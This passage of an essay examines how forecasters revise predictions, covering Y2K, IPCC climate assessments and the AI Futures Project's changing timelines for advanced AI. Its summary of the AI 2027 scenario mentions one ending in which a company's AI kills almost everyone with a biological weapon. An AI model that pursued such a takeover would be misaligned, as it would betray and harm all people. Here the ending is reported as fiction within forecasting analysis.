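The lack of a severity measure created a problem similar to the combined decision of 1976. WHO's alert phases depended on how far the virus had spread, so once it was everywhere, evidence that it was mild could not lower the phase. Some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, so a declaration based on spread also committed them to buying vaccine. With separate scales for spread and severity, they would have had a reason to order less.

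The committee warned that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic. It did not conclude from a mild one that the preparations had been excessive. A government can buy too much vaccine for a mild virus and still be unable to deliver enough for a dangerous one.

### Y2K and the problem of prevention

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared the programs would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies paid to fix this "millennium bug", or Y2K. The Conversation puts the cost at about $300 billion, and *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* gives a range of $200 billion to $500 billion. January 2000 passed with only minor trouble, either because the repairs had worked or because the danger had been small.

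The economist John Quiggin thinks the Y2K danger was mostly small. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) concluded that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. The best evidence is that countries that spent little, such as Italy and Paraguay, seem to have fared as well as the United States, which spent $100 billion. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* gave Russia, China and small African nations as further examples.

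But the comparison rules out less than it appears to.

| Explanation | Countries that spent much | Countries that spent little |
|---|---|---|
| Danger was large, and each country's repairs protected only itself | Few failures | Many failures |
| Danger was large, and repairs in some countries protected others | Few failures | Few failures |
| Danger was small | Few failures | Few failures |

Finding few failures in both groups is strong evidence against the first explanation, but it does not distinguish the second from the third. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) defended the second, arguing that multinational companies had fixed their systems everywhere, including in countries whose governments did little, and that early starters had paid more and then helped those that started late.

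To separate them, we would need to look at places that shared repairs did not reach. Quiggin points to schools and small businesses that had done almost nothing. The CFO replies that small organisations have simpler problems and can write invoices by hand while they fix a fault. The CFO thus largely concedes Quiggin's case for such organisations, because he reports that sceptics recommended this policy, "fix on failure", for everything except critical systems. The remaining disagreement is about banks, power companies and other large systems, few of which went unrepaired, so there is little to compare them with. Farhad Manjoo, a technology columnist, told WNYC Studios that some of the alarm was excessive and some of the danger was real, which seems about right.

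People could also have tested their forecasts before 2000. Many programs calculate with future dates, so some failures should have come early. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that the consulting firm Gartner expected about 30% of failures before 2000. At that rate, a company that expected ten serious failures in an unrepaired system should have expected three by the end of 1999. If its forecast was right, the chance of seeing none was about 5%. Sceptics took the quiet of 1999 as a sign that even unprepared countries would be fine, but they were in the minority.

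The lack of failures in 1999 was informative only about systems that nobody had repaired. A company that had just replaced its software would expect no failures, however serious the date problem was. Engineers could copy an unrepaired system, set its clock forward and count what broke. A public tally of these tests would have helped show how much damage the repairs were preventing and which kinds of system could wait. Managers had little reason to ask for one, because they would be blamed if a system they had left alone failed, while unnecessary repairs would look prudent if everything worked.

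### After-action reviews and near misses

Agencies often examine such episodes through an *after-action review*, a structured discussion of what people planned, what happened, why the two differed and what to change. The US Army developed the method for training, where it seems to work. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), pooled 46 samples and found that such reviews improved performance by about 25% on average. Ellis and Davidi, in *After-Event Reviews* (2005), found that Israeli soldiers who discussed both their successes and their failures after navigation exercises improved more than those who discussed only failures.

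The second finding suggests that agencies should also review warnings that ended well. But the soldiers had another exercise soon afterwards, while an earthquake agency may wait decades. The reviews after the 1992 Parkfield alert show another limit. All seven counties responded very positively and reported no significant criticisms. The counties had tested how fast officials could pass on a warning, but they could not test whether the warning was justified, which was a question for the outside scientists in the working group.

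Reviews can also go wrong because people misread luck. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a spacecraft project who had made questionable decisions. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

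In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar conditions by luck took more risks than those who did not. Both groups had the same information about the odds, so the earlier luck should have made no difference.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on what they notice about it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people prepared less for the next hurricane if they thought of a past one as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened. Officials can describe the mild pandemic of 2009 in either way, and their choice may affect the next budget more than any new evidence about flu. They would have less freedom to choose if they had written down,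 before the virus spread, how likely they thought a mild outcome was.

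## How climate scientists revise and report their projections

Climate scientists forecast decades ahead, as the peak oil forecasters did, so many of them will not live to see how their projections turn out. But they expect warming to happen gradually, so they can check the early years of a projection before the later ones arrive. They also have a regular public procedure for revising their views.

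### Regular assessments and fixed terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies founded in 1988, assesses published research and does none of its own. Thousands of scientists volunteer to assess this research, which the IPCC estimates at about 50,000 papers and studies a year. The IPCC issues a comprehensive assessment every five to seven years. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, the authors must answer each comment in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. The 2021 volume on physical science drew about 78,000 comments. Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line before approving it.

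Like the hurricane center's six-hourly forecasts, a new assessment is due whether or not anyone thinks the last one was wrong. But the interval between assessments is long, and governments can disagree about it. In April 2026 the climate news site Carbon Brief reported a deadlock over the timetable for the next assessment.

The authors also have to use fixed terms for uncertainty. In the 2007 assessment one working group had mostly stated likelihoods, while another had mixed likelihood with confidence, according to IPCC's *Annex A* (2010). Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set common rules. *Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. *Likelihood* is for findings to which authors can attach a probability:

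| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned authors that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and that estimates can stay anchored to earlier values. They suggested that each author write down a judgment before the group discusses it. This should reduce conformity, but Tetlock's experiments on accountability suggest that the notes should be kept private. In those experiments, people who recorded an opinion and expected to defend it showed the most one-sided reasoning.

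The IPCC's probability terms are easy to misread. When it calls a range "likely", there can be up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. Budescu and colleagues surveyed people in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) and found that they took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. People's interpretations were more accurate when the numbers were printed beside the words.

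### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2026

*Equilibrium climate sensitivity* is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it for the US National Academy of Sciences. Two groups of modellers had produced results near 2°C and 4°C, and the panel widened that range by half a degree at each end, to 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

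| Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | about 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

For decades the range hardly moved, which could mean that the Charney panel was lucky, that the evidence was weak, or that later authors were reluctant to leave a familiar number. The IPCC raised the lower end in 2007, so Imdieke is not quite right to say, in *Climate Sensitivity to CO2 Emissions*, that an assessment in 2020 changed the range for the first time in 40 years. The IPCC put the lower end back in 2013, after studies based on measured warming had begun to give low values. Models and evidence from ancient climates still gave higher ones, and the IPCC declined to give a best estimate because the evidence conflicted.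 Expert bodies rarely widen a range in public, but the IPCC was probably right to do so.

Scientists then explained much of the conflict. The oceans have warmed unevenly, in a pattern that has so far favoured low clouds that reflect sunlight. Most researchers expect this effect to weaken, in which case past warming understates future warming. In their 2020 assessment, Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence about climate sensitivity: how clouds and other processes respond to warming, how much the world has warmed since the nineteenth century, and what happened in ancient climates. The cooling of the last ice age counted strongly against very high values, and all three kinds of evidence counted against values below 2°C. On the website Skeptical Science, they gave a likely range of 2.6–4.1°C.

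Combining evidence narrows a range even when no single piece is precise. If three independent estimates follow bell curves with standard errors σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, the combined error σ is given by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_3^2}$$

Three independent estimates of 3°C, each with an error of 1.5°C, have a combined error of about 0.9°C. The assessment used a more elaborate Bayesian calculation based on the same principle. If the estimates share a mistaken assumption, the combined range will be too narrow.

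Many of the newest climate models available for the IPCC's 2021 report had high climate sensitivity, and some warmed faster than the real world had. The IPCC therefore used observed warming and other evidence to constrain its projections instead of taking the models' average, so the hottest models counted for less.

In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) examined how much the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024 should change estimates of climate sensitivity. They estimated the *transient climate response*, the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year. It is lower than equilibrium sensitivity because the deep ocean is slow to warm. Among 31 models, those that had warmed faster since 1975 also had a higher transient response. Boardman and colleagues fitted a line through the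 models and used it to estimate the transient response from observed warming, which gave 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28–2.33°C. An earlier study using the same method and data to 2019 had found 1.7°C, so the two hottest years on record raised the estimate only slightly.

Other scientists have drawn different estimates from the recent evidence. Boardman and colleagues cite a 2024 study that inferred an equilibrium sensitivity of about 2.2°C and a 2025 study by James Hansen and others that argued for 4.5°C. Much of the disagreement is about how much *aerosols*, the fine particles in air pollution, have cooled the planet. If aerosols have offset a lot of warming, the climate is more sensitive than the temperature record alone suggests. Satellite measurements also show that the Earth's energy imbalance, the rate at which it gains heat, is growing much faster than models predicted, and an article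 that Eos summarised puts the imbalance at almost double the predicted level. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025) found in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* that low-sensitivity models fail to reproduce this trend. This is evidence against the bottom of the sensitivity range, but it does not establish a value near the top.

### Errors in the physics and errors in emissions

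A temperature projection depends on how much greenhouse gas people will emit and on how the climate will respond. Scientists can be right about the climate's response and still make a badly wrong projection because they misjudged emissions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated these two sources of error when it compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures.

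They used *radiative forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. If a projection has warming ΔT while forcing rises by ΔF, the transient response it implies is

$$\text{TCR} = F_{2\times} \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

where *F*₂ₓ, about 3.7 watts, is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade from a forcing increase of 0.6 watts, and the world then warmed by 0.2°C while forcing rose by 0.4. The projection was 50% too high, but both cases imply a response of 1.85°C, so the fault was in the assumed emissions.

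Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 past projections with observed warming. Ten matched the warming over time, and 14 matched after adjusting for the difference between projected and actual forcing. The best-known projection that did not match was the middle scenario that Hansen and others published in 1988. It projected warming about 50% faster than observed, largely because it assumed higher emissions of methane and refrigerant gases than actually occurred. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricted those refrigerants, had only just been signed.

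Anyone can check this correction against public measurements, as with the hurricane center's allowance for harder storms, and it can also count against a model that got the temperature right by luck. But it can only show that the physics was sound. An engineer who built a sea wall for the 1988 scenario would have been misled whichever part of the forecast was wrong. A good record on global temperature is also weaker evidence about regional rainfall or how fast ice melts.

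### The false date for Himalayan glaciers

Raloff reported in *IPCC admits Himalayan glacier error* that the IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts claimed the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts, because many Himalayan glaciers are at least 200 metres thick, and a 200-metre glacier that thins by a metre a year will last 200 years.

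The IPCC took its 2035 date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers from a report by the conservation group WWF that was not based on peer-reviewed research, according to *Glaciologist responses to doubts over Himalayan melt* (Sustainability Matters, 2010). The claim went back to an interview a scientist gave in 1999 (Vaughan, 2010, *UN climate scientists review Himalayan glaciers claim*). In the same paragraph, the IPCC also projected that the glaciers would shrink to a fifth of their area by 2035. In a letter to *Science*, four glaciologists traced that figure to a 1996 study that gave the year as 2350.

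Reviewers had noticed problems before publication. One pointed out that the glaciers could not both vanish and keep a fifth of their area by the same year, and the Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors answered both in writing but kept the date. Written answers were meant to make authors take criticism seriously. They did not prevent this mistake, but they let outsiders see afterwards that the authors had been warned.

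In late 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper that questioned the alarm over Himalayan glaciers, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, dismissed it as "voodoo science". After journalists traced the source of the IPCC's date for the glaciers' disappearance, the IPCC (2010) expressed regret in a statement on 20 January. It admitted that it had not properly applied its standards of evidence, but stood by its broader conclusion that widespread loss of glaciers would affect water supplies. The error took up one paragraph in a 938-page volume (Doyle, 2010, *Himalayan glacier melt overstated*) and was not in the summary for policymakers. Skeptical Science (2010), which defends mainstream climate science, still called the response "far from exemplary".

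The IPCC and the UN secretary-general then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an outside review. Its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010 that the assessment process had been successful overall but needed reform. The committee wanted review editors, who check how authors respond to reviewers' comments, to use their authority more firmly. It also found that the impacts volume had assigned high confidence to some statements with little evidence and to others so vague that they were almost impossible to refute.

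The IPCC responded within months with new guidance on review editors, rules for using literature outside journals and a protocol for correcting errors in past reports. The protocol covers mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had, while new evidence is handled in the next assessment. This distinction is useful for any group with a record of forecasts, because the group can admit that an old claim was careless without implying that every revision corrects a careless claim. The 2010 guidance on likelihood and confidence came out of the same reforms.

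### The highest-emission scenario

The IPCC could correct its 2035 date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers within days of accepting that it was a mistake. Researchers argued for most of a decade over RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions, and the dispute continued after they replaced it.

RCP8.5 is named for the radiative forcing it reaches in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Modellers published it in 2011 as the highest of four standard pathways, and its successor, SSP5-8.5, was used in the 2021 IPCC assessment. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck* that RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. It required coal use to increase roughly fivefold by the end of the century. Actual emissions roughly followed the pathway until the early 2010s, then flattened.

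RCP8.5 was never a forecast by this report's definition, because nobody gave it a probability. It ranked at the 90th percentile of the scenarios that researchers had chosen to publish, which is little evidence of how likely it was. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the development of the pathways, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk case. But many papers described it as "business as usual", and readers took it as a prediction of where the world was heading without new policies.

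Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned the coal assumptions in the worst-case emissions scenario in 2017, and in 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters urged scientists to stop presenting that scenario as the most likely one. Pielke and Ritchie's *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021) called this misuse pervasive and argued that outdated scenarios were misleading both research and policy. The IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, but the scenario stayed in its projections and in much of the research that followed.

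In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, which sets out the design of seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. That round will inform the next assessment. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 had become implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

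In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues that the scenario was unsound from the start. It needed several times the world's proven coal reserves and assumed that solar power would improve more slowly than it had for decades. Pielke compares crediting climate policy to a father who extrapolates his son's growth spurt, concludes that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, arranges a good diet and then takes credit when the boy stops growing at six feet two.

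The scenario's defenders reply that in 2011 global emissions had just risen 30% in ten years and clean energy was expensive. But Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible. Current policies point to about 2.8°C of warming in 2100, which is 1.7°C below RCP8.5. The paper attributes roughly 0.7°C of that difference to policy and technology, because the average scenario without climate policy reached about 3.5°C. The remaining 1.0°C comes from having compared the world with an extreme case. Pielke could fairly answer that the other scenarios also relied on too much coal, which would make 0.7°C an overestimate.

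Climate modellers had reasons to keep a high scenario regardless of how plausible it was. Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, points out in *Scenarios, schmenarios* (2026) that strong forcing makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variation, and that a model reaching 4°C shows what a 4°C world would be like however it got there. These are good reasons to run the experiments, but they do not justify a paper on crop losses that presents the result as the expected future. Schmidt also complains that updating the scenarios seems to take a decade and says yearly updates should be possible. The previous set started from 2015 and was already out of date when many researchers began to use it.

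The final scenarios came out in September 2026. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new sets through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | Warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Old highest, SSP5-8.5 | 4.7°C | not given here |
| New high | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| New medium, current policies | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| New very low | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

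The lowest scenarios moved up slightly because emissions did not start to fall quickly after 2020, as they did in the earlier versions. Even in the very low scenario, warming now passes 1.5°C and peaks at around 1.8°C before it declines. The developers corrected both ends of the range, though the public argument was almost entirely about the top.

Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgment and decline to give probabilities, because estimating them requires assumptions that researchers disagree about. That is honest, but it does not remove the cause of the old dispute. If nobody states how unlikely the new high scenario is, or what trend in coal use would rule it out, critics and defenders may have the same argument in 2036. A rough range of probabilities from several teams would be better than none.

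The revision also had political consequences. On 16 May President Donald Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied four days later that it neither wrote the new scenarios nor owned the old ones. Delaying the correction gave critics more to criticize, since every year added more papers that treated RCP8.5 as the expected future. An agency that fears this kind of reaction may still be tempted to delay.

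### Understatement and alarm

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to understate dramatic outcomes, although critics usually suspect them of exaggerating. They attributed this to scientists' preference for restraint and fear of the embarrassment of a false alarm. One of their examples was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18–59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because too little research existed to estimate it. The IPCC explained the omission, but a reader who saw only the numbers would take 59 centimetres as the worst case.

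The examples do not prove a general bias, since there are overestimates too, most notably for the glaciers. The errors seem to vary with the subject. Projections of global temperature have been about right on average, though some recent models project too much warming. Ice has more often melted faster than scientists expected. Schmidt reports that none of the ice-sheet models in one comparison showed Greenland melting as fast as satellites observed, even when driven by RCP8.5. A sea-level forecast from those models could look reasonable because its overly high emissions offset its overly stable ice, so correcting only the emissions would make it worse.

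In October 2018 the IPCC reported that holding warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers and activists turned this into "12 years" to prevent catastrophe, and some people came to believe that scientists expected disaster in 2030. The IPCC had described what meeting one target would require and had not predicted any particular event that year. More warming does more harm both below and above 1.5°C.

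In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues asked the IPCC to challenge the slogan openly. They worried that a passed deadline could lead to cynicism, despair or acceptance of drastic emergency measures. Myles Allen, who helped write the 2018 report, also asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030. Defenders of the slogan could reply that a near date gets attention that a temperature target doesn't. That is probably true, but the Jehovah's Witnesses' 1975 date also got attention.

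Carbon Brief's *Guest post* put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that rate it will reach 1.5°C around 2030, and emissions are nowhere near a 45% cut. Groups that campaigned on "12 years" will have to explain what they meant and, if they described 2030 as the last chance, why anyone should keep trying. Those that told supporters each tenth of a degree matters can keep the same plan and aim for the lowest peak in warming still possible.

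### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Scientists who leave out a range often fear that including one will make the public trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants read a figure, such as the unemployment total, by itself. Others read it with a numerical range or a verbal warning that the true number might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. The range reduced trust in the number and its source very little, and the verbal warning reduced it somewhat more.

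These were mostly measurements of the present, and people may accept imprecision in those more easily than in forecasts of disaster. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues tested projections of sea level on a national sample of Americans. Adding a best and a worst case to the most likely rise increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The gain also disappeared when the message said that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. People seem to accept uncertainty more readily when it has limits, which is a problem for anyone who believes the limits are unknown.

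Reporting that experts disagree appears to do more damage than reporting a range. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 experiments in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) and found that reports of scientists disagreeing tended to have negative effects, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. The mayors who complained when officials published two probabilities for the Nankai Trough may have been reacting to the disagreement between the models. A single wide range might have caused less trouble, but it would have told readers less about why the scientists were unsure.

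Kerr, Schneider and colleagues later gave British participants either a one-sided, persuasive message or a balanced one that disclosed risks and uncertainties, about COVID-19 vaccines in one experiment and nuclear power in another (*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, 2022). Participants trusted the balanced message about vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more. Those who started out neutral or opposed trusted the balanced message more in both experiments. But people who read the persuasive message about nuclear power were more likely to vote for new plants, even though they trusted it less.

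So a campaigner who wants a particular decision this year may do better by hiding the uncertainty, while a forecaster who will need the same audience after the next revision has reason to state it. The experiments on snow forecasts tested changes, but only for a few inches of snow with two days' notice. The others measured reactions to a single message, and none followed people for years as a projection changed.

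## How AI timeline forecasts have been revised in public

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that matches human experts at nearly all mental work, though definitions vary. Forecasters of advanced AI revise much faster than climate scientists, who took most of a decade to drop their highest emissions scenario. Over 2025 and 2026, many AI forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier.

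The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is the best case to study because it publishes its old forecasts along with its new ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, used to work at OpenAI. Eli Lifland, who does much of the modelling, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

### A scenario named after its most likely year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company called OpenBrain. Early in 2027, its AI takes over nearly all of its coding, which speeds up its research. Within about a year, the company has *superintelligence*, AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. In one ending, the company slows down and switches to a safer design. In the other, it races China, and by 2030 its AI has killed almost everyone with a biological weapon.

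When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their median dates were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, because they thought AGI could easily take much longer than expected but not much less time. The website did not make this difference prominent, and in November 2025 they added a note to explain it.

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing the scenario in early 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept the original dates because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Like the climate scenarios, AI 2027 was partly out of date when people began to use it.

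### Both authors' medians from 2018 to 2026

AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sets out its authors' past medians, after several newspapers misreported a change in their forecasts.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – | Inferred from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
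| November 2020 | 2030 | – | None listed |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – | Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland had forgotten, but suspected faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
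| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland cited early results from the group's model and high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – | Kokotajlo accepted Lifland's argument about the gap between benchmark scores and real work |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland cited the finished model, but allowed for its being wrong |
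| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland cited corrections to the model and signs that AI had slowed some programmers. Kokotajlo cited a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo thought progress was slower than in the scenario. Lifland cited early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland adjusted the new model's output |

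Few of the groups in earlier sections kept records as frank as Lifland's. He wrote twice that he had forgotten why he changed his mind, and he admitted that the people around him were part of the reason he did so in 2024. In 2021 he had discounted the opinions of much the same sort of people.

Some of the early entries are less reliable because the authors reconstructed them long afterwards. Kokotajlo, for instance, guessed his median of 2070 in hindsight from a probability he had entered on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

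Some of the shift to later dates could be the drift seen with the unstable slope, but drift explains little of it. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. With a constant yearly chance of AGI, both would have moved by only nine months, the time that had passed.

### An outsider reads the code

The modellers published their code along with the scenario, and in June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined it. The model started from the *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The modellers estimated the time horizon an AI would need to be a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's coding far faster and more cheaply than its engineers,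 and projected when AI would reach that horizon.

They gave about 40% of the probability to a steady exponential trend and about 40% to a faster one, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. These intervals form a geometric series with a finite sum:

$$4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

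On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028, whether the starting horizon is 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. A Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, and its most likely date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

The modellers could reply that they used the curve only until the horizon reached their threshold, and titotal accepts that an equation can be a useful approximation over a short period. But the 10% figure largely determined the answer, and the original model treated it as known exactly. titotal also found the arguments for this particular curve thin. One was that companies had been releasing new models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this would make the recent trend look faster than it was.

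Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before it came out. He disagreed with much of it, but he dropped the argument about release dates and allowed for uncertainty about the 10% in an updated model that June. In July his median moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. In December the group replaced the model.

The IPCC's reviewers also questioned the date for the Himalayan glaciers, and the authors kept it anyway. titotal ran the code and showed what it did, which is harder to dismiss than a reviewer's doubt. But titotal found the problems only after the scenario had reached a large audience. Nearly a million people had visited the website within weeks, and far fewer will have read about the corrections.

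### Marking the scenario against events

In February 2026, the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the progress they could measure was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

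The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group also judged that AI had sped up research less than predicted, mainly because it now thought it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025.

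The time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which was drawn in error. The group reported both figures.

A later analysis raised the overall estimate to about 75%, and in August 2026 the group put it at 70–90%. Some of this increase probably comes from the group's decision in August to leave out its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench. Dropping predictions whose date has passed is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but a reader who sees 65% become 70–90% will probably think that AI has sped up by that much. The group also admitted that its section on mid-2026, in which China concentrates its AI projects, looked wrong.

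### Sooner again in April and August 2026

The authors now plan to update their forecasts every quarter. The first update, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for the *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The automated coder is defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier.

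The main evidence was that time horizons were growing faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both thought time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. After METR released a new version of its measurements and tested newer models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Sales of AI coding tools had also risen sharply.

Kokotajlo made another change that rested more on judgment. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, impressed him so much. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. So about a third of the change in his forecast came from his impression of one model. That impression may have been right, but other people can't check it as they can check METR's data.

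By August the group had concluded that the time horizon was a poor guide, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that it was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need 20:

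$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

The formula gives May 2028, but the present level of uplift is very uncertain. METR's experiment found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. If the true figure were 1.2, the formula would give May 2029.

Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, earlier than his simple formula implied, and he put the probability at 10% by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. The group was somewhat reassured that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but conceded that its members might have unintentionally chosen their estimates to confirm what they already believed.

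### The November update

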